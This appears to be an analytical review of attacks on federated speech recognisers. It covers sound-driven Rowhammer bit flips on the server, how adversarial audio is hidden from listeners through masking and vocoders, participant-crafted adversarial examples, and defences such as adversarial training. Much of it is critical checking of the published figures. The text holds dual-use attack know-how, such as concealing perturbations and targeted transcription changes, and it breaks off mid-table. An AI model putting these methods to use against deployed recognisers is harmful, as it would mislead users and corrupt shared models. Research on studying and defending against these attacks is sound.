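In an earlier version of the paper, the two-stage agent raised the overlap for the Conformer about sevenfold, from 9.3 percent without the agent's sound to 68.3 percent. An agent that trained in a single stage reached 53.9 percent. Clients in that comparison sent 0.05 percent of their changes. Two random selections of that size would share only about 0.05 percent of their members, so the 9.3 percent overlap shows that changes from ordinary speech are already strongly concentrated in some weights.

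This is good evidence that added sound can influence where updates fall, at least under these conditions. The attack may not need a learning agent, though, because any sound present in every recording might push all the clients' training in a similar direction. A constant hum at the same volume would be a useful comparison. The random split probably also helped, because it gave every client a similar mixture of voices, which likely made their updates more alike than those of real clients, who each record mostly one voice.

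### Is it enough to flip a bit?

In a separate test that involved no federated training, Yuan and colleagues measured how many accesses a real memory module can withstand before a bit flips. They tested one 16-gigabyte module, using a programmable chip in place of the usual memory controller so that they could open chosen rows directly. They had to open a row on one side of the target an average of 185,000 to 265,000 times to flip a bit, depending on the stored data. When they opened rows on both sides, the average was between 115,000 and 165,000. These counts were enough to cause errors in at least 95 percent of the rows.

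To connect the two experiments, the researchers estimated how often a server would open the same row between two refreshes:

$$\text{expected activations} = \text{repeated update rate} \times H_{\max}, \qquad H_{\max} = \frac{\text{bandwidth} \times \text{refresh period}}{\text{size of one update}}$$

$H_{\max}$ is the largest number of updates that the memory could take in during one refresh period. At full speed, the tested module can transfer about 1.2 gigabytes in 64 milliseconds. For the Conformer, the researchers put $H_{\max}$ at 296,000 when clients send 0.1 percent of their changes. With a repeated update rate of 69.5 percent, this gives

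$$0.695 \times 296{,}000 \approx 206{,}000$$

The average one-sided threshold is about 240,000, so the estimate falls 14 percent short. It exceeds the lowest of the four one-sided thresholds, 185,000, so on these figures a flip would be possible with favourable data in memory. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that the attack effectively causes bit flips on the server, but the methods section treats the comparison as a test of feasibility that doesn't guarantee a flip.

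The estimate depends on a very small update. The researchers define an update's size as including both the values and the information about where they belong. But their figure of 296,000 matches the values alone: 8,700 values of 4 bits each take up 4,350 bytes, and the memory can transfer about 296,000 such blocks in 64 milliseconds. A common way to record a value's position is a 4-byte number, which is eight times as large as the value itself. With it, an update has 39,150 bytes, and $H_{\max}$ falls to about 33,000. The estimate becomes

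$$0.695 \times 33{,}000 \approx 23{,}000$$

This is less than a tenth of the average threshold and a fifth of the lowest two-sided one. A more compact 3-byte position would raise it only to about 29,000.

The published figures for the other two speech models also match the values alone, without their positions. The table shows the effect of adding positions when clients send 0.1 percent of their changes. The last column uses 76 percent, the highest repeated update rate in the paper.

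| Model | Weights (millions) | Bits per value | Published $H_{\max}$ | $H_{\max}$ with 4-byte positions | Activations at 76 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer-CTC-S | 8.7 | 4 | 296,000 | 33,000 | 25,000 |
| Squeezeformer-XS | 9.0 | 4 | 286,000 | 32,000 | 24,000 |
| QuartzNet 5x5 | 6.7 | 8 | 192,000 | 38,000 | 29,000 |

If clients send only 0.05 percent of their changes, the updates are half as large and the last column doubles, to at most 58,000, which is still half the lowest threshold. The earlier version of the paper called the attack on QuartzNet successful because it estimated 273,000 activations at this setting. With positions included, that estimate drops to about 55,000.

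The attack is even harder against larger recognisers. The recogniser in Xiao and colleagues' system has 130 million weights, about 15 times as many as the Conformer. Even if its updates contained only 4-bit values and no positions, the estimate would be about 14,000.

### Could a server receive updates that fast?

The calculation uses 296,000 updates in 64 milliseconds, or about 4.6 million a second. Each client sends one update per round, so the simulated federation would produce at most 50 per round, and Xiao and colleagues' system of 128 phones would produce 128. Even if all 128 phones sent their updates at the same moment, they would supply only about 1/2,300 of the updates in the calculation.

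Yuan and colleagues state that $H_{\max}$ is an upper bound because it ignores the time that software and network protocols take. The expected number of activations they calculate from it is therefore an upper bound too. In the calculation, incoming updates also use the memory's entire bandwidth, which leaves none for reading and changing the model's weights.

The repeated update rate doesn't determine the number of accesses either. If 69.5 percent of the weights in each update are always the same ones, each of those weights changes in all 296,000 updates. But the rate would also be 69.5 percent if the set drifted, with each weight appearing in about three successive updates and never again. The real pattern could lie anywhere between these extremes. The drift matters less if the old and new weights share a memory row, which can hold thousands of 4-bit weights.

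The simulation also compared updates from successive training steps, but updates that reach a server within the same 64 milliseconds would come from different clients in the same round. The calculation therefore needs the overlap between different clients' updates.

The estimate could be too low in one respect, because it counts one activation per update and a server might open a row several times while processing thousands of changes. For 128 updates to cause 240,000 activations, each would have to open the row 1,875 times. An update with 8,700 values could do this in theory, if the server kept switching between rows and every access reached the main memory.

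The processor's cache makes this unlikely. As the researchers describe it, the network hardware writes an incoming update to memory, and the server then unpacks it and adds its values to the model. RDMA bypasses the cache only for the hardware's write, and the location of that write normally doesn't depend on which weights the update changes. If those writes did hammer the memory, they would do so even without added sound. The memory used in the addition does depend on which weights change, but a processor would normally use its cache for that step, and caches work best for small amounts of data in constant use. At 4 bits per weight, the whole Conformer takes up only about 4.4 megabytes, which would fit in the cache of many server processors.

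Researchers could settle much of this by running a federated server with the assumed optimisations and counting how often it opens each memory row. Neither version of the paper reports an end-to-end demonstration in which federated updates cause a bit flip.

### What would a flipped bit do?

The effect of a flip depends on which bit changes and how the server stores the weight. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the most significant bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, which would probably ruin the model's output. Flipping the least significant bit changes the weight by 0.00000006, which would have no noticeable effect. A 4-bit weight has 16 levels, so a single flip moves it by at most eight levels, for example from 3 to −5. The low precision that makes the activation estimate so high would therefore also limit the damage to the model.

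A few dozen well-chosen bit flips can reduce a model to random guessing, according to earlier research cited in *Model Poisoning Against Federated Model Adaptation with Chain of Bit-Flips* (Vuillod, Hector and colleagues, 2026). That paper studies chosen flips in federated learning, though on images and with a much more powerful attacker, who can run a program on one client's machine and flip selected bits in that client's copy of the model. Averaging weakens the effect. If a flip doubles a weight from 0.2 to 0.4 on one of five participating clients, the new average is only about 0.24.

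Vuillod and colleagues overcame this by planning a series of flips for each weight, one for each round when the server picks the victim, until the shared weight is close to the desired value. They needed up to 10 flips per round over 19 rounds to make an image classifier mislabel 94 percent of pictures containing a trigger.

Bit flips in the server's memory would avoid this dilution because they could alter the shared model directly. But an attacker using a loudspeaker couldn't choose which bits to flip, and the affected memory row might not contain the model, so the result would be closer to random damage than to a planned backdoor. Yuan and colleagues list this lack of control as one of their two main limitations, and add that the effects could be temporary. They suggest that a flip could disrupt training or accidentally give someone higher access rights on the server, but they demonstrate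 neither.

### What would change outside the simulation?

In these experiments, the program added the sound to the recordings digitally instead of playing it through a loudspeaker. It also added random noise and converted the mixture to 16,000 samples a second. In a room, the sound would also pick up echoes and change with the distance to the microphone.

Timing is an even bigger problem. The agent's input includes the clean recording, which its network processes both forwards and backwards, so it can use the end of a sentence to choose the sound for the beginning. A loudspeaker would have to play that sound before the person finishes the sentence. An attacker could instead train a single sound to work with any speech, but that sound might concentrate the updates less well.

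The sound also has to reach many clients. In the simulation, it reached all of them. If 5 percent of clients were near a loudspeaker, the sound would affect about 14,800 of the 296,000 updates in the calculation. A television or radio broadcast could reach far more devices, but it would play the same sound to all of them and affect only those recording speech for training at the time.

The attacker would need the clients' updates to train the agent as well. Yuan and colleagues give the secrecy of real systems as their other main limitation. Outsiders rarely know how a server combines updates or manages its memory, and without such feedback the agent could be much less effective. Training on the live system would also be slow, since 80,000 rounds at ten minutes each would take about a year and a half. The attacker would more likely train the agent on a simulated federation, using a copy of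 the model from a client they control, and hope that the sounds still work on the real one. The researchers suggest future work on attacks that transfer in this way and on agents that learn from much less feedback.

The assumed server is also a poor match for the assumed clients. The easiest microphones to reach are in phones and smart speakers, which connect over Wi-Fi or a mobile network, whereas RDMA mainly links machines within a data centre. A federation of institutions could have faster connections, but it would have few members, each sending a single update per round.

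### Defences against the attack

Yuan and colleagues propose defences at three points but don't present any of them as tested. Clients could filter their recordings or reject suspicious ones before training. Filtering should remove weak added sounds, and strong ones are easier to detect. The delay a client can tolerate limits how much it can do, but a phone that trains overnight should have plenty of time.

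The server's owner could also buy memory that resists Rowhammer better or refreshes more often. Refreshing every 32 milliseconds instead of 64 would halve the number of accesses between refreshes. Even the original estimate for the Conformer would then fall to about 103,000 accesses, below every threshold in the researchers' tests. They also recommend better error correction, but they cite research in which error-correcting memory failed to stop Rowhammer, so depending on it alone would be risky.

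Their third proposal is to check how optimisations interact before using them together. Sparse updates, fixed memory locations and direct network access are each harmless, but together they might give outsiders some influence over how the server uses its memory. The earlier version also suggests randomising where the server stores data. A simpler precaution would be to process updates over a longer time, because accesses in different refresh periods don't add up. Taking a second to combine 128 updates would barely lengthen a round that takes minutes.

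### Could the sound harm the recogniser without flipping any bits?

Concentrating the updates on fewer weights might do some damage by itself, because the rest of the model receives less training. Suppose each update changes 0.05 percent of the weights. If successive updates overlap by 9.3 percent, as is ordinary for the Conformer, 100 updates could reach at most 4.5 percent of the weights, compared with 1.6 percent at an overlap of 68.3 percent. This might slow the recogniser's learning, although some systems save the small changes they don't send and add them to later updates, which would reduce the problem. Yuan and colleagues did not measure word error rate, so it's unknown whether their sound harmed the recognisers, had no effect or made them more robust to noise.

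Whether sound could teach the model a particular error would depend on where the transcripts come from. In Xiao and colleagues' system, users correct the text. If a sound makes the phone write the wrong word and the user fixes it, the phone trains on a noisy recording with a correct transcript, which may help it resist the same sound later. If a system instead trained on its own uncorrected output, an attacker who fooled the recogniser with a sound played from across the room would also poison the training data with a false transcript.

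## How do attackers keep altered audio unnoticed, and is it really inaudible?

Whether an attacker needs to hide an altered sound depends on who could hear it. An attacker who owns a client can train it on obviously noisy audio, because the recordings never leave the device. An attacker who plays sound near other people's phones has to be more careful, because owners who hear something odd can look for the source, move away or delete the recording.

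"Unnoticed" can mean that a listener can't tell the altered recording from the original, that the listener hears some noise but doesn't find it suspicious, or only that the listener still understands the words correctly. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others, and some claims that a sound is imperceptible rest only on a numerical limit on how much the audio was changed.

### Limiting the change to each sample

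The simplest limit caps how much the attacker may change any single audio sample. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), which presented an early attack that could make a recogniser output a sentence the attacker chose, took this measure from research on images, where it caps the change to each pixel. In 16-bit audio, samples range from about −32,768 to 32,768. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of detecting adversarial audio, describes a change of 500 as fairly perceptible and gives the maximum in *Audio Adversarial Examples* as 100. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) says people can hear even those quieter changes.

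Yuan and colleagues describe sounds within their limit of 0.1 as practically imperceptible. If full scale is 1, as is usual for audio stored as decimals, that limit equals about 3,277 on the 16-bit scale, more than six times the change that *WaveGuard* calls fairly perceptible.

### Comparing the added sound with the speech

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, argue that limits on single samples correspond poorly to what people hear, because the ear responds to a sound's energy. They use the signal-to-noise ratio instead:

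$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Here $x_i$ are the speech samples and $\delta_i$ are the samples of the added sound. At 20 decibels, the added sound has a tenth of the speech's amplitude. At 0 decibels the two are equally strong, and below 0 the added sound is stronger.

The largest change to any sample and the signal-to-noise ratio can rank the same two alterations differently. Take a three-second recording of 48,000 samples with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05. A click that changes one sample by 0.5 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 decibels. A hiss that changes every sample by 0.01 gives a worse ratio, 14 decibels, even though its largest change is 50 times smaller. A listener would probably hear both the click and the hiss.

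Yuan and colleagues' limit allows a much louder sound than this hiss. If the added sound stays at 0.1 or −0.1 throughout, its root-mean-square amplitude is 0.1, and against the same speech the ratio is

$$20 \log_{10} \frac{0.05}{0.1} \approx -6 \text{ decibels}$$

The added sound would then be louder than the speech. To meet Xie and colleagues' requirement of at least 20 decibels, its root-mean-square amplitude could be at most 0.005. A sound at that level may still be audible, particularly when the speaker pauses. Xie and colleagues did not test their sounds on listeners. For comparison, *WaveGuard* gives 31 decibels as roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room.

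A single ratio for a whole recording can also hide a short, loud disturbance. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio is the average of the ratios, in decibels, for short pieces of the recording. *Dompteur* (2021) presents a defence that aims to force attackers to make audible changes. It uses this measure but calls it only a rough approximation of perceived quality, and it also reports listening tests.

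### What does Yuan and colleagues' penalty measure?

Yuan and colleagues' limit is only a ceiling. The reward for their learning agent also includes a penalty meant to keep the sound unobtrusive:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{perc}} = \lambda_1 \big\|\text{STFT}(x+\delta) - \text{STFT}(x)\big\|_F + \lambda_2\,\text{rms}(\delta)$$

The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) splits a sound into frequencies in each short window of time. The first term is the distance between the two spectrograms, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The second is the root-mean-square amplitude of the added sound. Both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, are 0.5.

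The first term subtracts the transform of the original speech from that of the altered speech. The transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so the original cancels out and only $\text{STFT}(\delta)$ remains. Both terms therefore measure only the strength of the added sound, and a noise gets the same penalty in a silent pause, where anyone could hear it, as under a loud vowel. The original would not cancel out if the program compared only the magnitudes of the frequencies, as many spectrogram distances do, but the printed formula doesn't do this.

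The penalty encourages the agent to stay well below the limit of 0.1, but a louder sound can still earn a higher total reward if it makes the clients' updates overlap more. Yuan and colleagues report neither the final loudness of the sounds nor a listening test, so their claim of stealth has little support.

### Hiding sound under speech

A better penalty would take into account that loud sounds hide quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called frequency masking. Qin and colleagues used it to attack a centrally trained recogniser. Their program divides the speech into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and finds the strongest frequencies in each. From these it calculates a masking threshold, the level below which a listener shouldn't notice an added sound at a given frequency. The attack then minimises

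$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\}$$

together with the usual loss for making the recogniser output the chosen sentence. Here $p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the added sound at frequency $k$, $\theta_x(k)$ is the masking threshold there, and $K$ is the number of frequencies. Suppose the threshold is 40 decibels at one frequency and 10 at another. An added sound of 35 decibels at the first costs nothing, while one of 15 decibels at the second exceeds the threshold by 5. The quieter addition is the one people would hear.

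Qin and colleagues found it hard to fool the recogniser and hide the change at the same time, so they first searched for a small change that fooled it. They then dropped the limit on how much any single sample could change and moved the change below the masking threshold. When the recogniser received the audio as a file, the attack produced the intended sentence every time.

An attacker with a loudspeaker would again have a timing problem, because the masking depends on what the phone's owner is about to say. The masking also largely disappears when the owner stops talking.

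### What do listeners notice?

In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 people judged whether recordings were clean. They rated 82 percent of the originals as clean, compared with 14 percent of ordinary adversarial examples and 36 percent of those that used masking. Making the masked examples robust as well lowered their figure to 6 percent.

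An attack can also rely on people hearing a noise without suspecting that it contains a command. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), 25 people listened to each of six examples and tried to pick the hidden phrase from a list of eight. For five of the examples, only one or two people chose correctly, when guessing would give about three. This is good evidence that people couldn't make out the command, but not that the noise was inaudible. Qin and colleagues note that the noise in one of the study's examples was stronger than the original audio.

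*VenoMave* tested whether people still heard the right digits in poisoned training recordings. The researchers took 20 recordings from each of 12 successful attacks, each in a version made with hearing thresholds and a version made without them, and asked 23 English speakers to transcribe a random selection. Their transcriptions matched the original labels for 87.1 percent of the recordings made without thresholds and 85.0 percent of those made with them, a difference that corresponds to five recordings out of 240.

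More than 85 percent of the poisoned recordings would therefore probably pass a check of their transcripts. The test didn't measure whether people heard noise, though. Listeners also transcribed some clean recordings, but the paper doesn't report their accuracy on those, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with the attack.

The thresholds made little difference partly because *VenoMave* applied them loosely. It let the added noise exceed the threshold by a fixed margin, and the listening test used 30 decibels, about 32 times the amplitude at which the noise should become audible. Tighter margins made the attack fail, as these results for a fixed amount of poisoned data show:

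| Margin above threshold | Attack success (%) | Segmental signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 86.7 | 2.17 | 0.17 |
| 50 decibels | 80.0 | 4.13 | 0.15 |
| 40 decibels | 66.7 | 3.54 | 0.17 |
| 30 decibels | 43.3 | 4.25 | 0.18 |
| 20 decibels | 0.0 | 4.61 | 0.17 |

The last column gives the largest change to a sample as a share of the loudest sample in the training data. These values hardly vary, even though the thresholds changed the noise enough to stop the attack.

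*VenoMave* concludes that hearing thresholds are less helpful for hiding noise in poisoning attacks than in adversarial examples. It suggests this is because an adversarial example can spread its changes over the whole recording, while the poison has to fit into short stretches. Each poisoned recording contains only 100 to 200 milliseconds of altered sound, which leaves few places to hide the noise. The short duration may also help the attacker, since a listener could mistake a brief disturbance for a recording fault.

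### From the loudspeaker to the recording

Yuan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could broadcast imperceptible high-frequency sound near a voice-controlled device. This method is subject to the same sampling limit as ultrasonic triggers. The simulation used 16,000 samples a second, so the sounds that concentrated the updates were almost certainly below 8,000 hertz, a range people can hear.

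There are exceptions. If a device skips the usual filtering before it reduces the sampling rate, a tone at 10,000 hertz appears in the recording at 6,000 hertz. Some microphones also distort strong ultrasound, creating a signal at audible frequencies inside the device. An attacker could exploit either effect, but Yuan and colleagues tested neither in their simulation.

Playing audio through the air also degrades its high frequencies. Small loudspeakers often reproduce them unevenly and send them out in a narrow beam, and air, carpets and curtains absorb them more than low ones. Walls add echoes that blur each sound into the next. *VenoMave* simulated how three rooms would affect the recording that its attack aims to make the system mishear. The attack succeeded in 86.7 percent of trials with the original file but in only 33.3 to 73.3 percent with the simulated rooms, and in each room the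 success rate was lowest with the longest echoes.

An attacker can prepare altered audio for playback in different rooms by optimising it over many simulated ones, as Qin and colleagues did. They found that a stronger change works in more rooms but is easier to hear.

Distance makes concealment even harder. In open space, a sound's amplitude halves when the distance doubles. Suppose the phone is 30 centimetres from its owner's mouth and the loudspeaker is three metres from the phone. To reach the microphone 20 decibels below the speech, the attacker's sound would have to be about as loud at its source as the owner's voice. To reach it at −6 decibels, the level Yuan and colleagues' limit allows, it would have to be about 26 decibels louder than the voice. Echoes add some sound at the phone, so in a real room the attacker could play the sound somewhat more quietly. Even so, people near the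 loudspeaker would hear the attack much more clearly than the phone would pick it up.

### Changes that sound like speech

Newer attacks avoid adding noise to the recording at all. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, alter a description of the speech and then rebuild the sound from it:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = V\big(E(x) + \delta\big)$$

The encoder $E$, a pretrained speech network, turns the recording into features that describe how it sounds and which speech sounds it contains. The attack adds a change $\delta$ of at most a tenth of the features' overall size, and a second network, the vocoder $V$, turns the altered features back into speech. The attack adjusts $\delta$ over 50 steps to make the correct transcript less likely, with a penalty for features that change abruptly and for extra energy above 6,000 hertz.

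The altered recordings raised Whisper-small's word error rate from 4.75 to 75.43 percent. Ten volunteers compared them with the originals and found 86 percent of the pairs indistinguishable. When the volunteers heard the altered recordings alone, they noticed no significant distortion in 92 percent. Their own transcripts had a word error rate of 5.47 percent.

This is much better evidence of stealth than a numerical limit, but the test has no result for unaltered recordings. The share of recordings that listeners accept also depends heavily on the question they are asked. Listeners in *An Integrated Algorithm* called only 82 percent of genuine originals clean, so the 92 percent here can't mean that altered speech sounds better than real speech. An attacker who needs many recordings also has more chances to be caught. If each recording independently has an 8 percent chance of sounding distorted,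 there is a 57 percent chance that at least one of ten will.

A limit on how much each sample can change can't describe this kind of attack, because a vocoder can change the whole waveform without changing how it sounds. A delay can do this too. Delaying a 1,000-hertz tone with a peak of 0.05 by half a millisecond turns every peak into a trough. The largest change is 0.1 and the signal-to-noise ratio is −6 decibels, exactly as for the noise that drowned out the speech in the earlier example, but nobody would notice the delay.

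Liao and colleagues likewise consider it meaningless to match such limits across different kinds of attack. They instead set each attack's strength using three programs that estimate how listeners would rate the audio. But all three programs scored the rebuilt speech worse than an attack that puts 0.64 seconds of artificial sound before the speech, which a listener might well notice. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) tried to improve on existing measures by collecting human ratings of 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips.

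Liao and colleagues also played 100 altered sentences through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 78.23 percent, compared with 7.45 percent for the originals played the same way. But the loudspeaker played the entire altered sentence, whereas an attacker near someone else's phone can only add sound to the owner's voice. The method would be better suited to altering a podcast, a voice message or the recordings on the attacker's own client. The experiments used recognisers that had already been trained centrally, so they don't show how training on altered speech would affect a federated model.

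A direct test of Yuan and colleagues' attack would be fairly simple. Researchers could play the learned sounds through a loudspeaker while someone dictates to a phone, and ask people in the room whether they hear anything unusual. Some trials should have no added sound, to show how often people report a noise that isn't there.

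## Can a participant use the shared model to craft inputs that fool it?

Yes, a participant can usually do this more easily than an outsider. Every client receives the shared weights, so a dishonest participant can compute adversarial examples from them with FGSM or PGD, the gradient methods described earlier. The altered sound must then reach another user's recogniser, for instance in a voice message or a video. The recogniser transcribes that recording incorrectly, but its weights don't change. The attacker may have sent only honest updates during training, in which case a server that checks updates would find nothing.

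Most research on such attacks in federated learning uses images. The closest speech experiments test a federated emotion classifier and speech recognisers trained without federated learning.

### How much does taking part help the attacker?

Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared participants with outsiders. They divided a collection of small photographs unevenly among 40 clients. Participants ran PGD on their own copy of the model, while outsiders first had to train a substitute. The table shows the percentage of images that the victims' models classified correctly:

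| Training method | Ordinary images | Attacked by a participant | Attacked by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93 | 0 | 2 |
| FedAvg with adversarial training | 80 | 30 | 77 |
| Personalised models | 76 | 13 | 21 |
| Personalised models with adversarial training | 66 | 48 | 62 |
| Each client trains alone | 38 | 33 | 38 |

Without a defence, outsiders did almost as much damage as participants. Adversarial training stopped most attacks by outsiders but far fewer by participants, so a company that tested it only against outsiders would overestimate how well it works. But the outsiders apparently trained their substitute model without adversarial training, and one trained with it might have worked better.

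A participant may not be able to read the weights easily. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, note that companies can encrypt the model or seal it inside an app, as they say Google's keyboard does. Their attacker therefore takes part honestly, keeps its training data and later uses it to train a substitute model. With data from five of the 100 clients, about 70 percent of the images that fooled the substitute also fooled the federated model. With data from seven clients, the rate was 80 percent. A stronger attack raised the rates to 81 and 85 percent. The abstract gives a different figure, over 80 percent with 3 percent of the data. All clients drew their images from one pool, so the attacker's data resembled everyone else's. Data from a phone that has recorded only one voice would probably produce a worse substitute.

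### Does fine-tuning on each device weaken the attack?

If clients adapt the shared model to their own data, the attacker's copy no longer matches the victim's. Kim and colleagues let clients continue training on their own images after federated training ended. Attacks from other clients became steadily less effective, but accuracy on ordinary images eventually fell because the models overfitted.

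For the personalised models in the table, clients jointly train three models, and each client mixes the three outputs in proportions that suit its data. This raised accuracy under a participant's attack from 0 to 13 percent. The true benefit may be larger, because the researchers measured ordinary accuracy on the victim's images but attacked with the attacker's images, which a personalised model might misclassify even unaltered. However, colluding clients who averaged their alterations fooled personalised models more often, unless those models also had adversarial training.

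Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, derived a limit on how differently two clients' models can respond to the same adversarial example $x'$:

$$\big|\ell_A(x') - \ell_V(x')\big| \;\le\; \iota\,\eta\,\Big(\sum_c \big|p_V(c) - p_A(c)\big|\Big)\sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\,G_{m-1-l}$$

Here $\ell_A$ and $\ell_V$ are the losses of the attacker's and the victim's models, and $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ are the shares of their data with label $c$. The two models start out identical and then train separately for $m$ steps of size $\eta$. $G$ is the largest gradient at each step, $b$ is the rate at which existing differences grow, and $\iota$ is the most that the loss can change for a given change in the weights. (The printed theorem omits the absolute values, so the differences between shares always cancel to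 zero, and it adds the last sum where the proof multiplies by it.)

Suppose one client's recordings are half "yes" and half "no", while another's are 80 percent "yes" and 20 percent "no". The differences in proportions add up to 0.6. If the proportions were the same, the limit would be zero and an attack on one model would work equally well on the other. More local steps raise the limit, which fits the results for fine-tuning. But the models can still be similar when the limit is high.

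The proof also assumes that examples with the same label look alike on every client, so two people who use the same words in different accents would count as having identical data. Uneven labels gave almost no protection in Xiong and colleagues' image experiments, where undefended models classified fewer than 1 percent of the adversarial examples correctly, whether or not the data were IID.

### An early test on emotional speech

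In *Robust Federated Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Chang, Laridi and colleagues (2022) attacked a federated model that classifies speech by emotion. This early evidence comes from a much simpler task than transcription, since the model only chooses one of seven labels for each recording. The data were 9,365 recordings of 68 Italian speakers, and training lasted 300 rounds.

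The attacker had a full copy of the finished model and altered the spectrograms with FGSM, PGD or DeepFool, which searches for the smallest alteration that changes the model's answer. The researchers tried two defences. For adversarial training, each client altered a random half of its recordings in every round after the first, then trained on both halves. For randomisation, the program enlarged each spectrogram by a small random amount and padded its edges to a fixed size before classifying it. This can disrupt an alteration that depends on exact positions in the spectrogram.

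The scores below are the average percentage of recordings classified correctly per emotion, so that common emotions don't count more than rare ones. The ranges cover three models, one trained against each attack:

| Defence | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Randomisation | 92.8 | 47.9 | 41.6 | 71.3 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2–96.0 | 89.7 | 87.3 | 2.0 |
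| Both | 94.6–95.3 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 72.3 |

Adversarial training worked very well against FGSM and PGD, and even slightly improved the scores on unaltered speech. But each model was tested only against the attack it was trained on. The same speakers also appeared in both the training and test data, so the scores could be lower for new voices.

Chang and colleagues attribute the poor result against DeepFool to its changes overfitting the particular model. A simpler possible explanation is that FGSM and PGD had a fixed perturbation budget, while DeepFool kept increasing the change until the model made a mistake, for up to five steps. Adversarial training might have forced DeepFool to make larger, more noticeable changes, which the score wouldn't show. DeepFool also makes its changes only 2 percent larger than needed, so a slight resizing can easily restore the correct answer.

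The randomisation results are probably too optimistic. Chang and colleagues applied the randomisation to finished adversarial examples, so the attacker never adapted to the defence. The resizing allows seven lengths and two heights, which, combined with every possible padding position, give only 175 versions of a spectrogram. An attacker could search for one alteration that works on most of them, much as Qin and colleagues optimised their audio over many simulated rooms.

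### Attacks on current speech recognisers

*Decoding Deception* (G, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) tests attacks on four existing open speech recognisers: Whisper-tiny, a compressed version of Whisper large-v3, Wav2Vec and DeepSpeech. The study involved no federated training, but in most tests the attacker had the model's weights, as a federated participant would.

With the largest perturbation budget, FGSM raised the word error rate on LibriSpeech from 5.6 to 64.8 percent for Whisper-tiny, from 3.3 to 45.4 for Wav2Vec and from 2.1 to 37.7 for the compressed large model. DeepSpeech's character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of words, rose from 4.5 to 51.4 percent.

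The noise was probably much louder than the paper reports for these results. FGSM changes every value by the full budget, so a budget ten times as large should lower the signal-to-noise ratio by 20 decibels. For Whisper-tiny, the reported ratio falls by only 9.5 decibels, from 34.8 to 25.3. The paper's poisoning results, which use the same budgets, show the expected 20-decibel drop. On that scale, the noise that raised Whisper-tiny's error rate to 64.8 percent would be about as strong as the speech, instead of nearly 15 decibels below it. Whisper-tiny's error rate rose only from 5.60 to 5.66 percent at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 35 decibels, a noise level the abstract describes as subtle yet impactful.

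Attacks in which the attacker chooses the output are more worrying. Using PGD on the compressed large model, the researchers changed "open YouTube" to "uninstall YouTube" at 22 decibels and "call 911" to "call 999" at 31 decibels. They estimate that such an attack takes five to ten minutes. These are individual examples, and the paper gives no success rate for such attacks.

An attacker without the weights had to add far more noise. The researchers also attacked Whisper using only its transcripts, by repeatedly making small changes to the sound and checking how much the transcript changed from the original. They reached a word error rate of at least 50 percent with noise only 1.5 to 4 decibels below the speech. At 4 decibels below, the noise has 63 percent of the speech's amplitude, compared with 8 percent at 22 decibels below. The two attacks had different targets and aims, so the comparison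 is rough, but it suggests that having the weights is a large advantage.

*Decoding Deception* also reports a poisoning test. The researchers used gradients to alter recordings and list higher error rates for larger changes, but they don't describe retraining any recogniser on the altered recordings. For DeepSpeech, several error rates are identical to those in the FGSM test. The results therefore seem to show how existing models transcribe altered speech and don't establish what a model would learn from it.

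### What adversarial training costs when clients differ

Adversarial training requires extra computation from clients. PGD with ten steps needs ten more gradient calculations for each altered recording, which is a heavy load for a phone.

Adversarial training can make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In image experiments reported in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), an ordinary federated model classified about 86 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. Models given PGD-based adversarial training classified 58 percent correctly when trained on IID data and 47 percent when trained on non-IID data. Under four attacks, their average accuracy was 32 and 27 percent, respectively. Newer forms of adversarial training lost less accuracy on ordinary pictures, but none exceeded 30 percent under attack when the data were non-IID.

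Zhang and colleagues suggest that uneven data harm federated adversarial training more than ordinary training. A client with few examples of a class also generates few adversarial examples of it, and these are harder to learn than clean ones. Its model therefore becomes more biased towards the common classes, and averaging models with different biases works poorly. *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (2021) also found a much larger loss of accuracy on non-IID data and suggests that the clients' models may be drifting apart.

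In Xiong and colleagues' tests, adversarial training kept accuracy under one attack at 82 percent with IID data but only 48 percent with non-IID data. They raised the non-IID accuracy to 53 percent by adding a filter that splits each image into components and learns to weaken the ones an attack exploits.

Chang and colleagues' emotion classifier didn't show this loss, perhaps because their speakers had recorded similar mixtures of emotions. The result may not hold for other signals. In *SAFE* (2026), a study of federated brain-signal classification, adversarial training alone significantly reduced accuracy on unaltered signals. For federated transcription, the loss of accuracy still needs measuring on clients with different accents and microphones.

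### Undoing the protection

A malicious client can also remove the robustness that honest clients have paid for. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, used model replacement, the scaling method described earlier, to swap a robust image model for a vulnerable one. Of the 40 clients, one was malicious, and it attacked in a single round:

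| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
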